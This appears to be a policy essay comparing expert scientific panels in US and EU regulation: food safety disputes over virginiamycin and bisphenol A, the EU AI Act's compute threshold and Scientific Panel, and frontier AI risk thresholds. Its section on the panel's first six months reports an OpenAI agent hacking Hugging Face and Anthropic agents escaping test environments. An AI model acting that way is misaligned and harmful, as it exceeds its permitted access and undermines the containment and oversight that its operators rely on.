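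The new panel met on 19 and 20 November and streamed much of the meeting online. AcademyHealth, a health-research organisation whose head had criticised the dismissals, thought that members asked the right questions but was more worried by the conduct of officials. Some members told the *Washington Post* that the department had removed references to race and ethnicity from the cervical cancer recommendation. When members asked whether the text should go back for public comment, they were told that the changes were only editorial. All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, and several had to sit out particular topics. The department used to ask candidates to sell investments that posed a conflict.

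The eight newcomers can block any new grade, which needs a two-thirds majority of 11 votes, but they need three other members to pass one or change an old one. Procedural and methodological decisions need only a simple majority of nine, so the newcomers and one ally could change how the task force weighs evidence or cost, and presumably the two-thirds rule itself.

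## EU food safety: departing from scientific opinions and choosing between them

Many of the American disputes over panels concern who appoints the experts and who may overrule them. EU food law settles both questions by giving the science and the decision to different institutions. The general food law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), calls the science risk assessment and the decision risk management. In risk assessment, scientists identify a hazard, estimate the dose at which it does harm and how much of it people eat, and describe the resulting risk. Risk management means weighing the policy options and choosing one.

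The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, assesses risks. The European Commission, which drafts most food rules, manages those risks with the member states, whose ministers sit in the Council. Article 6 requires these risk managers to "take into account" EFSA's opinions, other legitimate factors and, where the evidence is incomplete, the precautionary principle. This principle allows provisional measures against a possible harm that scientists have not yet confirmed. Risk managers must therefore consider EFSA's opinions but need not follow them.

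### How EFSA fills its panels

Eleven permanent panels of independent experts, each with at most 21 members, write most of EFSA's opinions. EFSA advertises the seats, and its executive director lists at least two suitable candidates for each. The management board chooses members from that list, considering their expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest, and appoints them for renewable five-year terms.

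The board has 35 voting members: one from each of the 27 member states, two from the Commission, two from the European Parliament, and four from consumer, environmental, farming and industry groups. Anyone who wanted to replace a panel would need the support of many board members, whereas a single EPA Administrator could dismiss all of CASAC. Governments and employers may not give members instructions that conflict with their independence, and Commission officials may attend meetings but not try to influence them. The Commission still has some indirect influence because it proposes the candidates for executive director and writes many of the questions the panels answer.

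An EFSA panel adopts its opinion by a majority of its members, so 11 votes are enough on a full panel. EFSA must record minority opinions, so the Commission can see what the members disagreed about. The US preventive-care task force prohibits minority opinions.

### Banning an antibiotic against advice

The leading case on such departures is older than EFSA. It concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to feed to pigs and poultry in low doses to make them grow faster. Denmark banned this use in early 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and to related medicines that hospitals needed for dangerous infections, and would then spread to people. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

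In December 1998 the Council banned it throughout the EU anyway, along with three other antibiotics. The Council did not wait for a working group on antibiotic resistance that another EU committee had already set up and that was due to report in mid-1999, according to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the litigation.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. The Court of First Instance, the EU's second-highest court, rejected the challenge in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because experts have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. But an institution that disregards an opinion must explain specifically where its findings differ and why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It may take those reasons from a further opinion by the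 same committee or from other evidence of at least equal weight. It may also rely on any parts of the committee's reasoning that it does not dispute.

The Council could meet this test because other experts supported its position. According to the court's press release, carried by Times Higher Education, the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, either immediately or gradually. Nobody had yet proved that giving these antibiotics to animals made infections in people resistant, but the court required only that the risk be more than hypothetical and supported by the available data. The committee had looked for an immediate danger, while the Council wanted to act before one appeared. Much of their disagreement was about how much risk to accept, which the court left to politicians.

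The manufacturer Alpharma lost a companion case over bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. According to the summary of that ruling on Lexploria, a legal database, the power to withdraw an additive without first obtaining the competent committee's opinion is exceptional. EU institutions therefore have more freedom to reject an opinion than to act without one.

The *Pfizer* test resembles the duty to explain that US judges apply to air-quality standards, under which a regulator who disputes the science needs scientific reasons. The EU test is stricter on paper because it compares the regulator's reasons with the panel's, while US courts ask only whether the reasons are sound. The difference may be small in practice, since both EU and US judges defer to the regulator on complex evidence. Whether the regulator wants a stricter or a weaker limit than its advisers probably matters more.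 The Council was stricter than its advisers and could use the precautionary principle to cover gaps in the evidence. An EU institution that wanted a weaker limit than its experts advised, as the EPA did for soot in 2006, could not rely on that principle.

Later rulings have limited what a company can gain when the Commission holds back from following advice. The European Court of Justice (2005), the EU's highest court, heard a damages claim over progesterone, a hormone used in veterinary medicines. The EU's veterinary committee had advised that progesterone needed no residue limit, but the Commission delayed acting on the advice. A lower court found the delay serious enough to make the Commission liable. The higher court disagreed because the Commission had discretion in a scientifically and politically difficult matter. In 2024 the same court let ministers set catch limits for some fish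 stocks despite advice to catch none.

### Bisphenol A: two numbers a thousandfold apart

In *Pfizer*, the Council had a single official opinion and a number of reports against it. The Commission's difficulty in 2023 was a disagreement between official expert bodies, whose safe doses for the same chemical differed by a factor of a thousand.

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the coatings that line food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, of 4 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) endorsed that assessment in *No health risk for consumers from Bisphenol A exposure* (2015). In 2016 the Commission asked EFSA to reassess BPA in light of new studies. EFSA proposed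 0.04 nanograms (ng, thousandths of a microgram) in its draft and set 0.2 ng in its final opinion, 20,000 times lower than the 2015 value.

*Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) used a conventional method but an unconventional starting point, a study in which the offspring of mice given BPA had a higher share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The panel converted the dose that raised the share by 40% into a human equivalent of 8.2 ng, using the conservative end of its estimate. It then divided by 50, the product of 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for the chance, which the panel put at 57% to 73%, that some other effect begins at a lower dose. The panel rounded the result, 0.16 ng, to 0.2 ng.

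The BfR derived a value of 200 ng for bisphenol A. It did not consider an increase in Th17 cells harmful in itself, because the mice were healthy. The *Position paper on bisphenol A* (2025) by the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the UK government, reports that the BfR relied instead on lower sperm counts in rats and started its calculation from a dose of 26 µg per kilogram.

Putting the German starting dose through EFSA's own conversion factors shows roughly where the gap comes from:

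| Step | Immune cells in mice (EFSA) | Sperm count in rats, with EFSA's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose in the animals | about 530 ng/kg | 26,000 ng/kg |
| Factor to convert to a human dose | 0.0155 | 0.1656 |
| Equivalent human dose | 8.2 ng/kg | about 4,300 ng/kg |
| Divide by | 50 | 25 |
| Tolerable daily intake | 0.16 ng/kg | about 170 ng/kg |

The second column is an illustration, since the BfR reached its 200 ng using ranges of values instead of single factors. In the illustration, the choice of effect accounts for a factor of about 49, the conversion from animal to human for about 11, and EFSA's extra margin for 2. Multiplied together, these give about 1,050.

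The BfR also disputes the conversion factor for mice. EFSA took it from an experiment that tracked BPA in the blood of one or two animals for an hour, while two other studies had followed enough animals for 24 hours and reached clearly different results. The BfR thinks the choice of factor alone makes EFSA's value 10 to 100 times too low. It also objects that the mice in the Th17 study lived in polycarbonate cages and ate feed that nobody had tested for BPA, so their true dose is unknown.

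The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has to judge traces of BPA that leach into drugs from their packaging, also rejected the new value. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that Th17 cells had increased in the mice but wanted direct evidence that such a change leads to disease. EFSA conceded that there was no direct causal link between these cells and the kind of allergy at issue, but it considered a change adverse if the evidence as a whole connected it to illness, even when no single study followed the animals from one to the other. EMA also cited a large American programme that found no immune harm in rats at low doses, and EFSA replied that the programme had not examined Th17 cells in mice.

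The criticism of the mouse study is strong, and the British committee agreed that Th17 cells were a poor basis for the value. But EFSA's low number does not depend on that study alone. Its panel found effects on reproduction and metabolism at similar doses, so in its view the tolerable intake would stay far below 200 ng even without the Th17 cells. The dispute is mainly over whether early biological changes, often measured in academic studies that do not follow the standard testing guidelines, should count as harm. The answer depends partly on science and partly on how cautious to be, as it does when deciding which effects of ozone are "adverse".

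The two numbers also include different safety margins. The BfR intended its value to protect 99% of the population with 95% confidence, which makes the accepted risk explicit, as a fishery council's P* does for overfishing. EFSA's 50 combines several cautious assumptions and is harder to interpret. In both cases the scientists chose the margin, although EU law leaves the level of protection to risk managers.

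### What the bodies must do when they diverge

Article 30 of the food law governs conflicts of this kind. In the version that applied in 2023, EFSA and the other body had to cooperate either to resolve a substantive divergence or to write and publish a joint document clarifying the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. If the other body was an EU agency, they also had to present the document to the Commission. EFSA and the medicines agency met in November 2022, failed to agree and wrote their joint report. EFSA and the BfR wrote a similar one. Under EFSA's procedure for national bodies, both sides post the joint document on their websites, and EFSA keeps a list of all such cases.

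The European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 30 in November 2025. As soon as EFSA identifies a potential divergence between its scientific opinion and another body's, it must now contact that body, and the two must try to resolve the divergence, aiming for a high level of protection for health and the environment. If they fail, their joint report must explain why they disagree, including any differences of method. Where EFSA and another EU body disagree over whether a substance meets the legal criteria for classification as hazardous, the Commission may ask the European Chemicals Agency to prepare a proposal to settle its classification.

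Neither version specifies which scientific opinion prevails or how the Commission should choose. In effect, Article 30 places a duty to explain on the scientists but not on the Commission, although a separate article on risk communication calls for openness about how risk managers reached a decision and which factors they considered.

The joint reports are still useful because they listed the points in dispute for the Commission. The Commission also had a way to reduce the dispute, since another article lets it ask EFSA, in cases of serious controversy, to commission studies that verify the evidence. Repeating the mouse experiment in BPA-free cages would have answered one of the BfR's objections, though it would have taken time.

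### The ban on BPA in food packaging

The Commission soon took EFSA's side. In August 2023, four months after the opinion, Commissioners Kyriakides and Sinkevicius (2023) wrote to campaigners that the Commission had "promptly initiated action to ban" BPA in materials that touch food. They did not mention the dissenting bodies. Member states approved the ban in July 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025), and it took effect in January 2025.

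EU rules previously let packaging release up to 50 µg of BPA into each kilogram of food. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), which contains the ban, explains why the Commission did not lower that limit instead. Even releases several times smaller could take people over EFSA's new tolerable intake, and no laboratory method could reliably measure a limit derived from that intake.

The argument about measurement holds only if the tolerable intake is very low. Under EFSA's value, a 60 kg adult who eats a kilogram of packaged food a day could take in 12 ng of BPA a day, so packaging could release no more than 0.012 µg per kilogram of food. That is about one-eightieth of the 1 µg per kilogram that tests must normally be able to detect under the regulation. The German value would allow 12 µg per kilogram, which is easy to measure. Even if regulators allotted packaging only a fifth of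 the tolerable intake, to allow for other sources, the limit would be 2.4 µg per kilogram, which is still measurable.

The Commission's case for a ban therefore depended on siding with EFSA in the dispute, but not on the exact figure of 0.2 ng. By the same arithmetic, any tolerable intake below about 17 ng would have made the limit too low for the tests to measure. If the BfR is right that the conversion factor made EFSA's value 10 to 100 times too low, and EFSA is right about everything else, the tolerable intake would be between 2 and 20 ng, and most of that range would still lead to a ban. With a tolerable intake of 200 ng, the Commission could have set a workable limit.

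Some tightening would have been reasonable whichever number the Commission chose. The BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* gives daily intakes of 130 to 410 ng per kilogram of body weight for adults and 40 to 870 ng for children and adolescents, so some people exceeded even the German value. These figures rest on data from 2008 to 2012, and exposure has probably fallen since. Nobody had up-to-date figures when the Commission acted, because EFSA had reused its 2015 estimates.

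Once the Commission accepted EFSA's number, it had little left to decide, mainly exemptions and timing. According to the article *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2023), published more than a year before the ban, a cut of this size would essentially end the use of BPA in food packaging. The Commission exempted certain filter membranes and the coatings of tanks that hold more than 1,000 litres because it expected almost no BPA to reach food from them. It let manufacturers sell most single-use packaging made with BPA until July 2026, and cans for fruit, vegetables and fish until January 2028.

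Following EFSA was also legally easier, because it left the Commission with no departure to justify under *Pfizer*. The regulation's recitals mention neither the medicines agency nor the BfR. To adopt the German value, the Commission would have needed reasons as scientific as EFSA's, but it could have taken them from the BfR's published assessment. The British committee did much the same in May 2024, adopting the German value because it found the approach more scientifically robust. A split between official bodies therefore makes the *Pfizer* test much easier to meet, since the regulator can find an expert opinion of similar standing on either side.

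The Commission's silence about the dissent is harder to defend than the ban itself. An American agency that ignored a sister agency's objections would risk losing in court for failing to consider an important aspect of the problem. Commission officials explained in the slides *EU ban on the use of bisphenol A (BPA)* (2024) that exceeding a tolerable intake indicates a need to act, though not necessarily an immediate risk. The Commission could have added that it preferred the more cautious of two respectable estimates. The Commission had relied on the precautionary principle when it extended restrictions on BPA in products for young children in 2018, but the 2024 regulation presents the wider ban as following from EFSA's opinion.

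The BPA ban covers only materials that touch food. The medicines agency continues to use its own methods to assess BPA that leaches from drug packaging and infusion bags, so it and the food safety authority can still reach different conclusions about the same dose.

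## The EU AI Act: its compute threshold and its Scientific Panel

Under EU food law, scientists assess a hazard before officials decide what to do about it. The EU reversed this order for the most capable AI models. The European Parliament and the Council wrote a threshold into the AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission appointed the independent experts who help it enforce the Act only in June 2026.

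### What a company owes above 10^25 operations

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task competently, as the models behind chatbots can. Article 51 of the Act places such a model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because there is no agreed way to measure this, the Act also sets a compute threshold, presuming that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models and adds that the class may change over time.

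A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A company can check that total against the model's size and training text, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advises regulators to require both estimates, since a large gap between them may reveal a mistake or a false report.

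Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking them.

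A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines extend this duty to the planning stage, because companies reserve computing power for a large model well in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics (Chapter V of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter). The provider bears the burden of proof. If it does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

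The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, using criteria in the Act that include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. Wrongly leaving out a dangerous model is therefore harder to correct than wrongly including a harmless one, because the maker of the harmless model has good reason to object, while the Commission has to notice the dangerous model or be alerted to it.

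### Who may change the number

Under Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, and it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states, but the Act does not require it to consult the Scientific Panel.

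Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary", so it has a duty to act but judges when that duty arises. In 2015 Sweden won a case in the EU's General Court against the Commission for missing a fixed deadline to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a challenger would have to prove that a change had become necessary. That would be hard because the Commission has so much technical discretion.

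Governments and experts have been asking for changes to the threshold since at least mid-2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who now sits on the Scientific Panel, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already allowed rebuttal, so the aim was presumably to make it easier.

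The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

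In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time to comply with its rules for high-risk AI systems, but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The Commission's accounts of its November meetings with member states and with the panel do not mention a new threshold.

### Raising or lowering it

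The most detailed published advice is a study by Erben and colleagues, commissioned from outside experts by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the enforcement authority to review it twice a year with technical experts. They also suggest tying it to the frontier, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

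They acknowledge that science alone cannot settle the number, because it depends on what the threshold is for. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a line meant to follow the largest models has to rise. Companies also learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, by about a factor of six each year according to Ho and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so a line meant to catch every model of a given ability has to fall. Suppose that 10^25 matched the largest training runs at the end of 2023, and that both trends continued:

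| Purpose of the threshold | Level needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match the largest training runs | About 10^27 |
| Catch models within a tenth of the largest runs | About 10^26 |
| Catch any model as capable as the leaders of 2023 | About 5 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 20,000. Two scientists who recommend 10^26 and 10^23 may agree on every measurement and disagree only about whether a capability that was alarming in 2023 is still alarming. Erben and colleagues note that society may adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models to defend against it. That would support letting older capabilities drop out of the class.

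The regulator's limited capacity to check models is another argument for a higher threshold, but a weak one. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about two people per model if the class has 15 models, and less than one if it has 40. But the duties in Article 55 fall on companies, and the Commission may choose which models to examine closely. Requiring a company to test its own model and report incidents is useful even if no official repeats the tests. A better argument is the cost to companies, especially smaller European ones that train models well behind the leaders.

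### Whether operations measure risk

Compute has practical advantages over other measures. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders may be able to verify the amount from records of chips and cloud services without seeing the model's code. Large training runs are expensive, so the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Compute also tracks general ability to some extent. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, the models trained with more operations were better at predicting text.

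Compute tracks capability most closely in pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. It is a poor guide to how well a model does any one task, and regulators worry about particular tasks, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. Companies can also improve a model a lot after pre-training with fairly little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, to improve its reasoning. Models that reason at length before answering also use compute after training has ended, which the threshold does not count. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also cites distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

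In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If the Commission had followed the 2025 advice and raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have removed the presumption from most of these models. It could still have designated them individually, but it would have had to make the case for each.

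Even a threshold that aims only at the 10 to 20 most advanced models can therefore miss its target, because an efficient company's best model may use less compute than a wasteful company's mediocre one. Compute is still useful. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a model trained with 10^26 operations is unlikely to be weak. Most errors are capable models falling below the threshold, which is a reason to keep the threshold low and make rebuttal easy. That approach would mean more paperwork for companies whose models are not especially dangerous.

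Compute figures are also hard to check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but if algorithms are improving this fast, an honest company with better algorithms would often look suspicious. In November 2026, several civil-society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

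The Joint Research Centre has published five other outside studies, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities directly (Joint Research Centre, 2025). *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, on the grounds that some harms, such as harm from biased answers, grow with the number of users even if the model is not especially capable. The Commission must make an individual decision to apply such criteria to a model below the 10^25 threshold, and the Scientific Panel is best placed to ask for one.

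### Sixty experts

Article 68 of the Act provides the panel's legal basis, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025. It appointed 60 members, the legal maximum, on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on providers began to apply (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

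Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough qualified people apply, and at least four fifths of the members must come from those countries. The European Commission's list has 11 members from elsewhere, including Bengio, who is Canadian. The quotas spread the seats widely, but a country with five outstanding candidates can seat only three of them. The rules relax the one-member minimum, but not the four-fifths share, if meeting the minimum would leave gaps in expertise.

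Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. They must publish declarations of interest that also cover close relatives. The regulation restricts ties to the Commission less. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel's list, had been named Lead Scientific Adviser, which the rules on ties to AI companies would not prevent.

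The panel has some protection compared with the US air-quality committee, whose members the EPA's Administrator can dismiss by email. The Commission may end the membership of those who resign or who break the rules on independence and confidentiality. Its call for candidates (European Commission, 2025) also provides for replacing those who can no longer contribute effectively, which is a vaguer ground. But all members' two-year terms end together in mid-2028, and the Commission can renew whichever members it likes, so it could remake the panel then without dismissing anyone.

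The Commission also has a good deal of control over the panel's daily work. It appoints the chair after the members recommend one, and they have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. For each task the Commission, in consultation with the chair, may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. Members are paid for tasks requested by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but not for work they start themselves. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority, but its secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run, must propose the rules and agree to them.

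### From a suspicion to a decision

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they may do at any time without a request from the Commission.
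2. The alert describes the facts and the reasons for concern and names the provider's contact point.
3. A simple majority of the panel's members approves it. With 60 members that means 31, so a 30 to 30 split blocks it.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides within two weeks whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that arrives.
5. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider for changes, and the Commission may designate the model. The panel's secretariat, after consulting the chair, names a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on these measures.
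6. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office must therefore evaluate and decide, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers. Nothing in the regulation requires the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The general duty in the EU treaties to state reasons for legal acts might apply to a closed alert, though it would be difficult to say whose legal rights the closure had changed.

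The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". This requirement does not expressly mention alerts. An alert that the AI Office closed in two weeks might never become public, so closing it would have few political consequences.

Suspicion is a low standard of proof, so a member could reasonably vote for an alert while thinking the risk is probably not real. If members split over an alert, outsiders may never learn why, since neither the Act nor the regulation requires the panel to record dissent or publish its votes. The panel's rules of procedure could add a duty to record minority opinions, like the one that applies to the food safety authority's panels, if the secretariat agreed.

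The rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who had not read the text would count towards the majority, which would make an alert easier to issue but less persuasive.

Members can also ask for information that a company has not published. The rapporteur for a task needs the authorisation of at least a third of the panel (20 members) and must show that the task would fail without the information. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. A minority too small to issue an alert can therefore try to get evidence that might persuade the others. But under the regulation, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company hands over, and they must keep it confidential. Read literally,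 this means the other 57 members would vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it.

Finally, the panel advises on evaluating and classifying models. Its tasks under Article 68, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include helping to develop ways of evaluating models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) also lists advice on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The panel would most obviously comment on the 10^25 threshold as part of this advisory work.

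| Power | Members needed out of 60 | What the Commission must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 31 | Evaluate it and decide within two weeks | Investigate, designate the model, or close the alert |
| Request for company information | 20 | Decide within two weeks and give reasons for refusing | Demand the information from the company |
| Advice on classification or test methods | Left to the panel's own rules | Publish it, apart from confidential parts | Follow it or not |

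The panel's advice on the threshold falls slightly below the weakest of the four degrees of binding force, since the Commission can change the number without consulting it. An alert resembles a trigger rule in that it obliges the AI Office to take a decision, but it places no duty on companies until the AI Office or the Commission acts. Only the request for information carries an express duty to explain. The *Pfizer* test could strengthen the panel's position by requiring the Commission to have scientific reasons of comparable quality for any measure that contradicts the panel's published opinion. It would do little for a closed alert, because there would be no measure to challenge.

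### The panel's first six months

The panel's work so far has responded to events. Stan reported that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to discuss models escaping control, how far people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

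The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The panel influenced an enforcement action in this way, but its influence depended on the AI Office wanting its help, not on its formal powers.

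The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and began to define its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The compute threshold is not on that list, although members may propose other topics. The chair had presented the panel to the member states five days before that meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a published opinion or a qualified alert. That is not surprising for 60 part-time experts after six months, but it leaves the voting rules and the two-week deadline untested.

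On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission can do so without an alert from the Scientific Panel. It may then still appoint individual panel members to evaluate the companies' models, but the regulation guarantees the panel an advisory role only in measures that follow an alert.

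## Designing a panel for frontier AI risk thresholds

The EU's Scientific Panel can warn that a model is dangerous, but no rule requires anyone to ask it how much danger is acceptable. A panel on risk thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have to determine how likely a given model is to cause a disaster and whether that likelihood is above the limit. That is closer to the question American fisheries scientists answer.

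The panel would first need a definition of the disaster. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, offers one that covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, if a frontier model contributed materially to it, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The panel could estimate the chance of such an incident in the year after a model's release, but somebody would still have to decide what chance is acceptable.

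### Limits on risk, capability and compute

A risk threshold limits the chance of a harm of a given severity. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have used such limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

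A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, and a compute threshold on how many operations a company used to train it. Both could follow from a risk threshold, in a chain like the one in American fisheries. A regulator would decide how much risk to accept, experts would work out which capabilities push the risk above that level, and the compute total would show which models are worth testing. In practice, different people set the capability and compute thresholds, and hardly anyone has set the risk threshold that both are supposed to be based on.

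| Threshold | Example | Who sets it today |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a defined disaster | Hardly anyone, for AI |
| Capability | The model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a well-defended network | Companies, in their safety frameworks |
| Compute | 10^25 training operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Legislatures |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic risks, as of January 2026. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Magic, a smaller developer, used a threshold that is easier to measure, a reduction of at least ten times in an expert attacker's cost of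 finding unknown software flaws. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had no threshold for it.

These thresholds use a capability as a stand-in for a risk, and companies rarely say how large a risk they mean. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The scores are the researchers' judgements of documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But an outsider who doesn't know a company's risk tolerance can't check whether its capability thresholds are set at the right level.

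Some companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could let total risk rise unnoticed, since each release becomes the baseline for the next.

SB 53 nonetheless requires large developers to publish one of these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company with a precise threshold therefore runs more legal risk than one with a vague threshold, which gives companies a bad incentive to keep their thresholds vague.

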